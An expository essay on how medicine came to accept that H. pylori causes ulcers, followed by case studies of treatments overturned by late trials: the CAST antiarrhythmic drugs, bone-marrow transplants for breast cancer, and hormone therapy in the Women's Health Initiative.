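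In 1940 two American doctors, A. Stone Freedberg and L. E. Barron, reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of patients with ulcers. Their study was small and inconclusive. They also warned that the stain pathologists normally used detected these bacteria poorly, and that a silver stain was better.

The warning matters because the dyes pathologists usually use, haematoxylin and eosin, make bacteria easy to overlook. A thin slice of stomach is nearly transparent until it is dyed. These dyes turn cell nuclei blue and most other things pink, which shows the structure of the tissue very well but makes a small pale bacterium hard to see in pink mucus. A silver stain deposits metal on the bacteria, so they look black and thicker than they are.

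In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a much larger study. He examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints, and found no spiral bacteria in any of them. He stained the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, although he cited Freedberg and Barron's paper.

Palmer found the bacterium in none of his subjects, which is strange in hindsight. In Perth in 1982, researchers found it in half of the patients whose stomachs looked normal. Suppose that only a third of Palmer's subjects, or about 390 people, carried it. If his method had detected it in just 1% of infected stomachs, he would have expected about four cases, and the chance of finding none would have been about 2%. His method must therefore have missed the bacterium almost every time. Another 10,000 biopsies with the same stain would have added nothing,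 and his test had hardly more chance of exposing the error than the Greenland longitudes had.

Many later accounts still treat Palmer's study as having closed the question. A history of *Helicobacter* that Marshall co-wrote describes gastric bacteriology after 1954 as "frozen in ice". The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this episode as the example for his network model of scientific communication. He thinks one can hardly criticize the individual scientists who dropped the bacterial theory after such a study.

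Radomski and colleagues checked whether the bacterial theory still had much support before Palmer's paper appeared in 1954. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer published from 1943 to 1953 and obtained 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea at any length. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. A wider search of the same database found 10 papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria in the eleven years before Palmer's paper and 13 in the eleven years from 1954, so the number of such papers did not collapse after it appeared.

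This is good evidence against the claim that one bad study misled a whole profession. It is weaker evidence about what happened instead, since the search covers one language and one database and starts in 1943, when the bacterial idea may already have been fading for decades. Radomski and colleagues also could not count who had cited Palmer, because the citation records for those years are too incomplete. But their finding explains how a cheap, weak test could pass for a decisive one, because in 1954 hardly anyone supported the bacterial idea and would have questioned the stain.

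In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer think the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Šešelja and Weber had similarly asked whether continental drift deserved investigation in Wegener's day. The case for pursuing the bacterial theory is stronger in one respect, because a pathologist in 1954 could have repeated Palmer's study with a silver stain on tissue already in the laboratory.

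### Why acid looked like the cause

PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1* begins the history of the acid theory with William Beaumont, a doctor who studied digestion in a fur trader who had survived a gunshot wound to the stomach in 1822. Ivan Pavlov later showed in dogs that the vagus nerve stimulates the stomach to produce acid. In 1910 the surgeon Karl Schwarz coined the rule "no acid, no ulcer".

The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt then showed that a high level of acid alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and Owens introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the vagus nerve so that the stomach makes less acid. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

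Radomski and colleagues found that suspected causes of ulcers besides acid included diet, heredity, stress and an "ulcer personality", though the review *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* describes acid as the only recognized cause. Stomach trouble was so common among soldiers in the Second World War that British doctors called it military dyspepsia, and this made stress seem a likely cause. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell expressed the risk of an ulcer as the ratio of everything that promotes ulcers to the body's resistance, and their list of causes did not include bacteria. A doctor of the time who doubted that acid alone caused ulcers therefore had several other explanations to consider before infection.

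Drugs that block acid seemed to confirm the theory. Cimetidine (sold as Tagamet) came into use in the 1970s, followed by ranitidine (Zantac). The physician Kimball Atwood, writing on Science-Based Medicine, notes that treatments that neutralized or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment, and they healed again when patients resumed it.

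Both theories predict this, though gastroenterologists understandably found it convincing. Whether acid causes the sore alone or eats into a lining already damaged by bacteria, less acid will let the sore heal. Later research even suggested that the infection increases acid secretion, which would explain why many ulcer patients had too much acid. The relapses fitted the bacterial theory better, because treatment had left the bacteria alive. But a defender of the acid theory could say that a patient who makes too much acid will go on making it when the pills run out, and nobody knew for certain why some people made too much.

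One doctor did ask for a proper test. John Lykoudis (d. 1980), a general practitioner in a small Greek town, concluded in 1958 that ulcers come from an infection, and he treated them with a pill that combined three antibiotics with vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect success, though his notes do not include every patient's outcome. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he proposed to the Greek health minister that professors at a state hospital treat 50 patients with his pill and 50 in the usual way. The authorities refused, and in 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine.

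Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but that the authorities had some reason to doubt him. Lykoudis had never seen, grown or identified the bacteria, and his evidence was mostly testimonials, which a quack would also have offered. That seems a fair account of why nobody believed him, but it is a poor reason for refusing a trial of 100 patients, especially as he had offered to let his opponents run it.

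### Warren and Marshall in Perth

By the 1970s doctors could easily collect fresh stomach tissue from living patients. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, credits this to the flexible endoscope, a glass-fibre tube that a doctor passes down the throat to see the stomach and snip off samples. Basil Hirschowitz and colleagues built the first in 1957. Earlier instruments were stiff and uncomfortable, and could not reach parts of the stomach.

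In June 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria on an inflamed stomach lining in one of these samples. He examined them at higher magnification, then ordered a silver stain, which he had used before to look for syphilis, and saw a large number of them. A careful observer could find the bacteria without silver, but the stain made them obvious. Over the next two years he found them in many more samples, usually together with gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). Only the cells next to the bacteria showed damage.

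Two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, reported bacteria alongside ulcers in 1975, before Warren did, but the organism they grew was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which was different from the one Warren saw. Warren couldn't interest gastroenterologists in his finding until 1981, when a trainee named Barry Marshall needed a research project.

The bacterium was difficult to grow because it needs an atmosphere with little oxygen and takes much longer than most bacteria to form a visible colony. The laboratory staff used methods microbiologists developed in the 1970s for a similar group, *Campylobacter*, and threw away more than thirty cultures because nothing had appeared after two days. Over Easter 1982 they left one in the incubator for five days, and colonies grew. Atwood doubts that anyone could have done this much earlier, since the first successful culture of any *Helicobacter*, from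 mice, dates from 1968.

Meanwhile Marshall and his colleagues had started a larger study. Between April and June 1982 they took samples from 100 patients due for an endoscopy. Separate departments recorded the questionnaires, the endoscopy reports and the laboratory results, and nobody saw a patient's complete record until the statistician had all the data, so Marshall's hopes could not influence what anyone saw under the microscope. Marshall and Warren published the results in *The Lancet* in 1984. According to Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, they had found the bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in 77% of those with gastric ulcers, but also in 50% of patients whose stomachs looked normal.

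It is hard to put down to luck that all 13 patients carried the bacterium. If each had had an even chance of carrying it, all 13 would have done so about once in 8,000 tries. But a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, as Marshall and Warren acknowledged. Ulcers might instead have made it easier for the bacteria to grow. Marshall and Warren thought this unlikely, because they had found the bacteria in people without ulcers and had not found them concentrated around the edges of gastric ulcers. The 50% figure was also a problem, since anyone who blames the bacterium has to explain why most people who carry it never get an ulcer.

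Many gastroenterologists were hostile. In January 1983 Marshall submitted the findings to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which rejected his paper but accepted 59 of the 67 it received for its meeting. Later that year Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, heard him speak and thought he was a madman. Microbiologists were more receptive, and several went home to look for the bacterium themselves.

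### What drinking the bacteria showed

In the 1880s, Robert Koch and his colleague Friedrich Loeffler worked out the traditional standard for proving that a germ causes a disease. The researcher has to find the germ consistently in the diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and produce the disease with that culture. Marshall and Warren had done the first two, but they failed at the third when they tried to infect pigs.

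In July 1984 Marshall drank a culture containing about a billion of the bacteria, after an endoscopy had shown that his stomach was healthy. A week later he was vomiting and had foul breath. A second endoscopy on the tenth day found inflammation and large numbers of the bacteria. On the fourteenth day he started taking tinidazole, an antibiotic, and his symptoms went away within 24 hours.

Popular accounts often wrongly say that Marshall gave himself an ulcer, as does the title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. He gave himself gastritis, which was what he had intended, according to Good Morning America (2009). The experiment showed that the bacterium can colonize and inflame a healthy stomach, rather than only moving into stomachs that something else has damaged. This mattered because many sceptics thought the bacterium was harmless. But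 Marshall was the only subject, he knew what he had swallowed, and he recovered before an ulcer could form, so the experiment provided no direct evidence about ulcers.

If about one infected person in ten eventually gets an ulcer, Marshall could most likely have left his infection untreated for decades without developing one. An adequate test of this kind would have meant infecting hundreds of healthy volunteers and watching them for years, which no ethics committee would allow.

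### Why the decisive test was a treatment trial

Researchers could also test whether bacteria caused ulcers by clearing the infection in people who already had them. This raised no special ethical difficulty, because the treatment might help the patients. Counting healed ulcers after a few weeks was not enough, however, because healing was only a proxy for cure and acid-blocking drugs were already very good at healing ulcers.

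The theories predict different outcomes after treatment stops. If excess acid is the whole cause, ulcers should come back in most patients, whichever drug healed them. If the bacterium is the cause, ulcers should return in patients who still carry it but not in the rest. An ulcer may take months to come back, so the trial has to follow patients for a year or more.

Between April 1985 and August 1987, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues recruited 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of either cimetidine or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacterium in the laboratory. Each patient also received either tinidazole or a placebo, making four groups. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors who managed them knew the laboratory findings. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best, clearing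 the infection in 20 of 27 patients.

The researchers published the results in 1988. After ten weeks, the ulcer had healed in 92% of patients with no detectable infection and 61% of those still infected. Twelve months later, ulcers had come back in 21% of patients whose infection had cleared and 84% of those whose infection had not. In a seven-year follow-up, researchers found an active ulcer in 3% of uninfected patients and 20% of infected ones.

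Those percentages compare patients who lost the infection with patients who kept it, and randomization did not determine who lost it. Patients who took all their pills might also have been healthier or more careful in other ways. A rough correction for the bismuth and tinidazole group is to count all its patients together. If the 20 who lost the infection relapsed at 21% and the other seven at 84%, the whole group would relapse at about 37%. That is well above 21%, but still less than half the rate in patients who kept the infection.

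Critics had a better objection, which Peterson raised in 1991. Bismuth turns stools black, so many patients could guess which drug they were taking. It may also protect the stomach lining directly, so the bismuth itself, rather than the death of the bacteria, might have kept the ulcers away. David Graham's group in Houston had meanwhile found that 95% of the patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone relapsed within two years, all of them still infected. That confirmed how badly acid-blocking drugs did in the long run, but Graham's alternative treatment also contained bismuth, so the objection still applied.

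Hentschel and colleagues in Austria tested antibiotics without bismuth. They gave some patients ranitidine alone and others ranitidine with two antibiotics, amoxicillin and metronidazole. By Thagard's account of their 1993 report, ulcers came back in 85% of patients on ranitidine alone and in 2% of those who also got antibiotics. Both groups took the same acid blocker and neither took bismuth, so acid and bismuth could not explain the gap. The 2%, like the figures from Perth, may cover only patients whose infection cleared. But even if the antibiotics had failed in one patient in ten, and those patients had relapsed at the 85% rate, the relapse rate in the antibiotic group would have been only about 10%.

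The acid theory was partly right. Acid does damage, and reducing it helps patients recover. In 1995 de Boer and colleagues in the Netherlands reported that bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and 98% when they added omeprazole, a stronger acid blocker. The error was thinking that doctors had to keep controlling acid for life because there was no other cause they could remove.

### The 1994 panel and the doctors' prescriptions

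In February 1994, a consensus panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium. The panel considered the marked fall in relapses after treatment the strongest evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers. It found the evidence for gastric ulcers similar to that for duodenal ulcers, but more limited. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* dates general acceptance to this panel. The paper also counts how often words for ulcers and for infection occur together in abstracts, and by that measure infection overtook stress as the suspected cause only in 2001. Word counts are a crude measure of belief, though, because papers on stress and ulcers stayed in the database after most specialists had changed their minds.

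Some specialists remained unconvinced. In 1995 John Graham (no connection with the Houston group) argued in *The Lancet* that nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting an animal or a person, so Koch's standard remained unmet and the panel should not have recommended antibiotics. Thagard answers that meeting the standard is sufficient to prove cause but not necessary. Doctors accept that bacteria cause typhoid fever and leprosy without being able to reproduce the human illness in animals. Koch's last step is convincing because the researcher changes something and observes what follows, and curing a disease by killing the germ is convincing for the same reason.

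Most American doctors went on prescribing as before. *Delayed Gratification* (Tanenbaum, 2005) cites a study by Munnangi and Sonnenberg, who found that in 1995 American doctors still treated about 75% of ulcers mainly with acid-reducing drugs and only 5% with antibiotics. A few years earlier, only about 1% of doctors had treated the infection. Munnangi and Sonnenberg believed that most European doctors were already using antibiotics.

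Fewer doctors probably disagreed with the panel than the 5% figure suggests. A course of antibiotics takes a week or two and may never need repeating, while patients on acid-blocking drugs come back for years. A count of ulcer treatments in any given year will therefore include more prescriptions for acid-blocking drugs than doctors' opinions would suggest. But correcting for this is very unlikely to turn the 5% into a majority.

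The panel may have slowed the switch to antibiotics. It said that no doctor should prescribe them without first testing for the infection, and the most accurate test was an endoscopy, which was expensive and unpleasant. About 19 in 20 patients with duodenal ulcers had the infection, so doctors would have had to test about twenty patients to spare one an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Mark Feldman replied to the panel that antibiotics can have serious side effects, that the existing drugs were safe and effective, and that doctors who stayed with them "should not be considered old-fashioned". David Graham's group had already designed a breath test that could detect the infection without an endoscopy. The patient swallows urea labelled with a carbon isotope. The bacterium breaks down the urea, and the isotope appears in the patient's breath.

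In the late 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advertised the cure for ulcers directly to patients. One of its television advertisements showed an old woman leaving her doctor's office delighted to have an infection, because an infection can be cured. The agency's decision to advertise the cure several years after the panel suggests that many doctors were still not offering it.

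### Was acceptance slow?

Weintraub gives the popular view that the medical elite thought it knew what caused ulcers and did not want to hear otherwise. The rejected conference paper, the talk of madness and the case of Lykoudis support this view. Marshall had expected doctors to be treating ulcers mainly with antibiotics by 1985. Munnangi and Sonnenberg called it amazing that most American doctors were still not using them in the mid-1990s.

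Atwood and others argue that doctors changed their minds at about the speed the evidence allowed. In 1984 Marshall and Warren had a correlation and one sick volunteer. Existing drugs already healed nine ulcers in ten, and antibiotics were riskier. Doctors also did not know which antibiotic to use until someone had grown the bacterium, and the treatment that finally worked combined several drugs. The first randomized trial with long follow-up appeared in 1988, a trial that answered the main objection to it appeared in 1993, and the panel made its recommendation in 1994.

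Thagard explains both the rejection and the later acceptance of the bacterial theory with a model he calls explanatory coherence. In this model, a person's beliefs form a network. Two beliefs support each other if one explains the other, and conflict if they contradict each other or compete to explain the same fact. People settle on the set of beliefs that satisfies as many of these links as possible, with extra weight for direct observations. In 1983 a typical gastroenterologist believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and that acid explained why Tagamet worked. The bacterial theory conflicted with both beliefs, and the bacteria on Warren's slides could be dismissed as contamination. By 1995 many laboratories had seen the bacteria and several trials had cured ulcers with antibiotics, so the same kind of reasoning led gastroenterologists to accept the theory.

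Thagard prefers this to a calculation of probabilities because he thinks any choice of numbers would be arbitrary. Fano and Macchia's estimate for continental drift somewhat supports his view, since two modest changes flip it from likely to unlikely. His model also accounts for differences between people. Marshall was new to gastroenterology and had trained in infectious diseases, so he had less to give up. Microbiologists had no stake in the acid theory and quickly accepted the bacterium.

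It explains why people disbelieved Marshall, but whether they should have tested his idea also depends on the burden of the test. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, of whom as many as 25 million could expect an ulcer. Suppose that a cure would spare each of them one week of illness, and that a doctor gave the bacterial theory a 1% chance of being right and the trial an even chance of showing it. The expected gain is then 125,000 weeks, or about 2,400 years, of illness avoided. Following 100 patients for a year would take 100 patient-years, even if every day counted as lost. A sceptic who called the theory crazy would therefore still have had an excellent reason to fund the trial.

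Several sceptics went on to study the bacterium themselves. David Forman, a British cancer researcher, thought Marshall's claims were totally crazy but worth disproving, and his own research persuaded him that the bacterium is a major factor in both ulcers and stomach cancer. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on it. Scientists published more than 3,000 papers on the bacterium in the dozen or so years after 1983, so the profession was not ignoring the claims.

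So Atwood's reading fits the years from 1984 to 1994 well. Marshall's group began recruiting within a year of the *Lancet* paper and published the one-year results soon after obtaining them, and most specialists changed their minds within about a year of the Austrian trial. Nobody could have gone much faster, except perhaps by designing the first trial without bismuth. The charge of unreasonable resistance fits better before and after that period. Before 1980, pathologists ignored a printed warning about a stain, and the Greek authorities turned down a trial that would have cost them very little. After 1994, many American doctors kept prescribing drugs that they had good reason to know would not cure their patients.

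The dates of the three delays look like this:

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Marshall and Warren's *Lancet* paper, 1984 | The Austrian trial, 1993 | 9 years |
| Before agreement | 1993 | The US consensus panel, 1994 | About 1 year |
| Before practice changes | 1994 | Between 1997 and 2005, in the United States | 3 to 11 years |

The starting date in the first row is the most disputable. The delay was 35 years if the first serious challenge was Lykoudis's claim of 1958, and 53 years, almost as long as for drift, if it was Freedberg and Barron's paper. But if the 1988 trial was decisive, the delay was only four years before the test and six before agreement. The range in the last row reflects poor data on prescriptions after 1995. The advertising campaign shows that practice had not caught up by about 1997, but by 2005, according to Tanenbaum, doctors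 cured most of their ulcer patients with antibiotics.

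## Medical treatments overturned by late trials, 1989 to 2019

American doctors took years to adopt antibiotics for ulcers after trials had shown that they worked. Doctors also make the opposite mistake, adopting a treatment years before anyone has tested it properly. If a more rigorous trial then finds the treatment no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, researchers call this a medical reversal. In the three cases below, doctors had plausible reasons for the treatment, and the trial came late partly because so many of them already believed in it.

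### Heart drugs and the CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, badly timed heartbeats. By the 1980s, a large body of research had shown that survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly from a collapse of the heart's rhythm. Drug companies had medicines that suppress extra beats. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by the cardiologist Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health, describes the reasoning of the time, which was that suppressing the extra beats should lower the risk. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this basis.

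Using extra beats as a proxy for the risk of death made trials far smaller. The British cardiologist John Hampton, in an essay for the James Lind Library, recalls planning a trial around 1980 for which about 100 patients seemed enough to show a 25% fall in serious rhythm disturbances. Showing a 25% fall in deaths takes many more. If 4% of patients die within a year and a drug would cut that to 3%, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, or about a hundred times Hampton's total.

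The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the proxy when companies applied to sell two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of the decision. Before the decision, the FDA and the companies organized a conference on whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who led the panel with company support, prevented critical discussion of the proxy, and most of the speakers favoured it. Several people at the FDA acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them.

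Leefmann's discussion of bias assumes that Holman's account is right, so it rests on one scholar's reconstruction. If Holman is right, the companies had partly arranged the agreement that ordinary doctors saw in the field. The drugs' labels covered life-threatening rhythms and milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to many patients whose extra beats caused no symptoms.

Cardiologists already had some evidence against the proxy. Beta-blockers, an older group of heart drugs, had reduced deaths after heart attacks in a Norwegian trial published in 1981. Hampton's group found that beta-blockers had little or no effect on extra beats, which suggested that a drug could save lives without suppressing extra beats. But the group lost interest in beta-blockers and moved on to lorcainide, which did suppress them.

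In the lorcainide trial, 9 of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, nine or more of the ten deaths would fall in the drug group in about one of every 120 such trials. Hampton and his colleagues attributed the difference to chance. They had not named death as an outcome in advance, and the rules of clinical trials treat an unplanned finding only as a hypothesis for further study. That rule is sound, but nobody did the further study. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results appeared only in 1993, after the group had put the words "publication bias" in the title.

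A few doctors wanted a trial that counted deaths, but many others thought it would be unethical to give a placebo to patients who they believed obviously needed the drugs. The sceptics eventually got their trial. The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, dates a pilot study of 500 patients to 1982 and the start of the full trial to 1987. CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had six or more extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. Each patient first took one of three drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

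This design favored the drugs, because the investigators had already excluded the patients in whom the drugs failed to suppress the beats. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 2,309 recruits, of whom 1,727 responded and were randomly assigned to a drug or placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 of 755 against 26 of 743, or 8.3% against 3.5%. For every 21 patients who took the drugs for ten months, one more died than would have on placebo.

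About 1,500 patients on these two drugs and their placebo were enough to answer the question in CAST only because the harm was so large. Detecting a modest benefit would have taken several times as many. The investigators continued the trial with the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part early too. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later article on how they chose the drugs, too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in the first two weeks.

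The proxy failed for two likely reasons. A damaged heart is prone both to extra beats and to stopping, so the beats can predict death without causing it. The drugs can also cause dangerous rhythms, especially when the heart is short of blood. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a drug's effect on a proxy must reliably predict its effect on the outcome that matters. A correlation between the two in untreated patients does not establish that. Lauer still sees a place for proxies, since many drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes, but he wants more trials that count deaths and suggests using existing patient registries to make them cheaper.

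*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), an editorial by the cardiologist James Maloney, describes how news of the result spread. The trial's safety board saw the deaths on 11 April 1989, and by 26 April the warning was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs. Doctors were furious that their patients had heard the news as soon as they had, and the Ohio State Medical Association considered an emergency resolution about it. Maloney notes the government's defence that telling doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. That defence is strong, since there was an extra death for every 21 patients in ten months.

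The number of people the drugs killed is uncertain. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) was a response to Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which compared the death toll to the lives lost in a war. If all 200,000 users had been like the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused a little under 10,000 excess deaths in ten months. Many users were not, because doctors also prescribed the drugs for other rhythm disorders, but doctors had been prescribing them for several years rather than ten months. A toll in the thousands is very plausible, but a more exact estimate depends on who was taking the drugs, which nobody recorded.

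Some cardiologists think their colleagues have since applied the result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts the warning for patients who have had a heart attack but objects that doctors also applied it to many heart conditions that CAST did not study.

### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy kills cells that divide quickly, and in the laboratory higher doses kill more cancer cells. In patients, the dose is limited because high doses also kill bone marrow, which makes blood cells. In the 1980s doctors began to remove some of a patient's marrow, give her several times the usual dose, and then put the marrow back. Early studies without control groups reported that tumours shrank more often in women with advanced breast cancer and that some of the women lived unusually long.

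These studies relied on tumour shrinkage, which is a proxy for survival. The doctors had also chosen women who were young and fit enough to stand the treatment, and whose tumours had often already responded to ordinary chemotherapy. Such women tend to live longer whatever treatment they get next. In 1992 David Eddy, a doctor who specialized in weighing medical evidence, reviewed the studies in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* and found no good evidence that the transplants worked better than ordinary treatment.

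Insurers at first refused to pay for bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, which they called experimental. Doctors, hospitals, patients' groups and newspapers pressed for coverage, and it was hard to argue in public that a dying woman should wait for a trial. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to pay for hers. After that most insurers covered the transplants, and several states required them to.

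The US National Cancer Institute had been supporting randomized trials since about 1990. Once insurers paid for transplants, a woman could have one outside a trial, whereas joining a trial gave her only an even chance of getting one. Doctors who believed in the treatment were reluctant to suggest the trials. One trial, run from Philadelphia, took seven years to recruit 553 women with advanced cancer, and only 199 of them were randomized. Two larger American trials randomized 785 and 540 women whose cancer had spread to many lymph nodes, and also took most of the decade.

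The three trials together randomized about 1,500 women and assigned roughly 770 of them a transplant. An estimated 23,000 to 40,000 American women had the treatment for breast cancer, so only two or three in every hundred had it in a trial that could show whether it worked. At an average of 3,000 transplants a year, the trials could have enrolled enough women in about six months if they had been the only way to get the treatment. Enrollment would have taken longer in practice, because many women would not have met the entry rules or would have refused randomization, but it would not have taken seven years.

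In May 1999 researchers presented results from several trials of high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer at a conference in Atlanta. Most found no gain in survival, but Werner Bezwoda of South Africa reported a large benefit. American investigators went to Johannesburg in early 2000 to check his records and found that the records did not support his report. He admitted to misrepresenting his results. An earlier trial of his, published in 1995 with equally striking results, had helped persuade doctors to use the treatment. The journal later retracted that paper.

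In the Philadelphia trial, 32% of the women who had a transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those who continued ordinary chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the trial of 785 women, the comparison group got an intermediate dose that did not require a transplant, and 71% of each group were alive after five years. Thirty-three women died from the high-dose treatment and none from the intermediate dose. In a 2011 analysis of 15 trials in 6,210 women with earlier-stage cancer, transplants delayed relapse somewhat but did not clearly lengthen life. At best, the treatment therefore has a small benefit that the trials were too small to establish, far less than doctors had promised in 1993.

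The main obstacle to these trials was finding volunteers, because patients could be certain of getting a transplant outside a trial but had only a chance of getting one inside it. Money was a smaller obstacle. A transplant cost very roughly $80,000 to $150,000 in the early 1990s, so even at the lower price, 30,000 of them cost $2.4 billion, far more than any trial of the treatment.

An insurer can change this by paying for a treatment only inside a trial. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes one such case. In 2005 the FDA allowed a stent, a small mesh tube, to be used to hold open narrowed arteries in the brain, relying on a single study without a control group. In 2006 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, decided to pay for the procedure only within a randomized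 trial, and it kept that policy in 2008 despite pressure from the manufacturer. In the trial, reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, against 5.8% of those on medical treatment. Only a few hundred Americans had received the device. The agency probably had an easier task than the breast-cancer insurers, since few patients knew about the stent and no jury had ruled on it.

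### Hormone therapy and the Women's Health Initiative

After menopause a woman's ovaries make very little oestrogen. Doctors have prescribed oestrogen since the 1940s, and it relieves hot flushes and slows bone loss. In the 1970s researchers found that oestrogen alone raised the risk of cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone, a progestin, for women who still had a womb. By the 1990s these hormones were among the most commonly prescribed medicines in the United States, and many doctors gave them to healthy older women to prevent heart disease.

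This belief rested mainly on observational studies. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 American nurses by questionnaire, women who took hormones had roughly 40% to 50% less heart disease than women who did not. But the women who took hormones were also, on average, wealthier, slimmer and more likely to see a doctor. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured differences could still have explained the result, as in Crile's matched comparison of breast-cancer operations.

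A trial could show whether hormone therapy prevented heart attacks, but these are uncommon among women in their fifties, so it needed many thousands of women and years of follow-up. Some doctors also thought it wrong to give a placebo when the benefit seemed so clear. In 1991 Bernadine Healy, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large trials and an observational study. Its two hormone trials enrolled women aged 50 to 79 between 1993 and 1998. One compared oestrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 women with a womb. The other compared oestrogen alone with a placebo in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy.

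In July 2002 the investigators stopped the trial of the combined hormones after an average of 5.2 years, about three years early, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The table gives the number of women affected each year out of every 10,000:

| Outcome | Oestrogen plus progestin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 |
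| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 |

The rows above deaths add up to about 20 extra serious events a year for every 10,000 women, or one woman in a hundred over five years. That risk is small for a woman who wants relief from severe hot flushes, but it left healthy women with no reason to take the pills only to prevent heart disease. The trial of oestrogen alone also ended early, in 2004, with more strokes, fewer hip fractures and no clear effect on heart disease.

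*Economic Return From the Women's Health Initiative Estrogen Plus Progestin Clinical Trial* (2014), by Joshua Roth and colleagues, compares the trial's cost, about $260 million in 2012 dollars, with the value of its results. Roth and colleagues modelled the ten years after 2002 with and without the trial's findings. They estimated that 4.3 million fewer women used the combined hormones because of the findings, with 126,000 fewer cases of breast cancer, 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease and 263,000 more fractures. Valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, they estimated a net return of $37.1 billion, or about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial.

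In the rule for when a test is worth running, that makes L, the loss avoided, about $37.4 billion and C, the cost, $0.26 billion. If the trial was sure to expose the error, it was worth running for anyone who thought the accepted view had more than a 0.7% chance of being wrong. Even a cardiologist who was 98% sure that hormones protected the heart should have wanted the trial. No drug company had the same reason to pay for it, because patients and insurers gained while the company lost sales.

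The estimate of the return assumes that the women who stopped treatment were better off for it, which is doubtful for some of them. Philip Sarrel and colleagues estimated in 2013 that between 18,601 and 91,610 American women in their fifties, all without a womb, had died early over ten years because they avoided oestrogen. They based the figures on deaths among younger women in the trial of oestrogen alone, a small subgroup that supports only a rough estimate, as the wide range suggests. But women did give up oestrogen alone after a result about a different treatment.

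The women in the hormone trials were 63 on average, while most women who want relief from hot flushes are around 50. In 2007 the investigators combined the two trials and grouped the women by time since menopause. Among those within ten years of menopause, the rate of heart disease on hormones was 0.76 times the rate on placebo. Among those more than twenty years past it, the ratio was 1.28. This pattern fits the timing hypothesis, which holds that oestrogen helps healthy arteries and harms diseased ones. But the confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 0.50 to 1.16, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a small harm.

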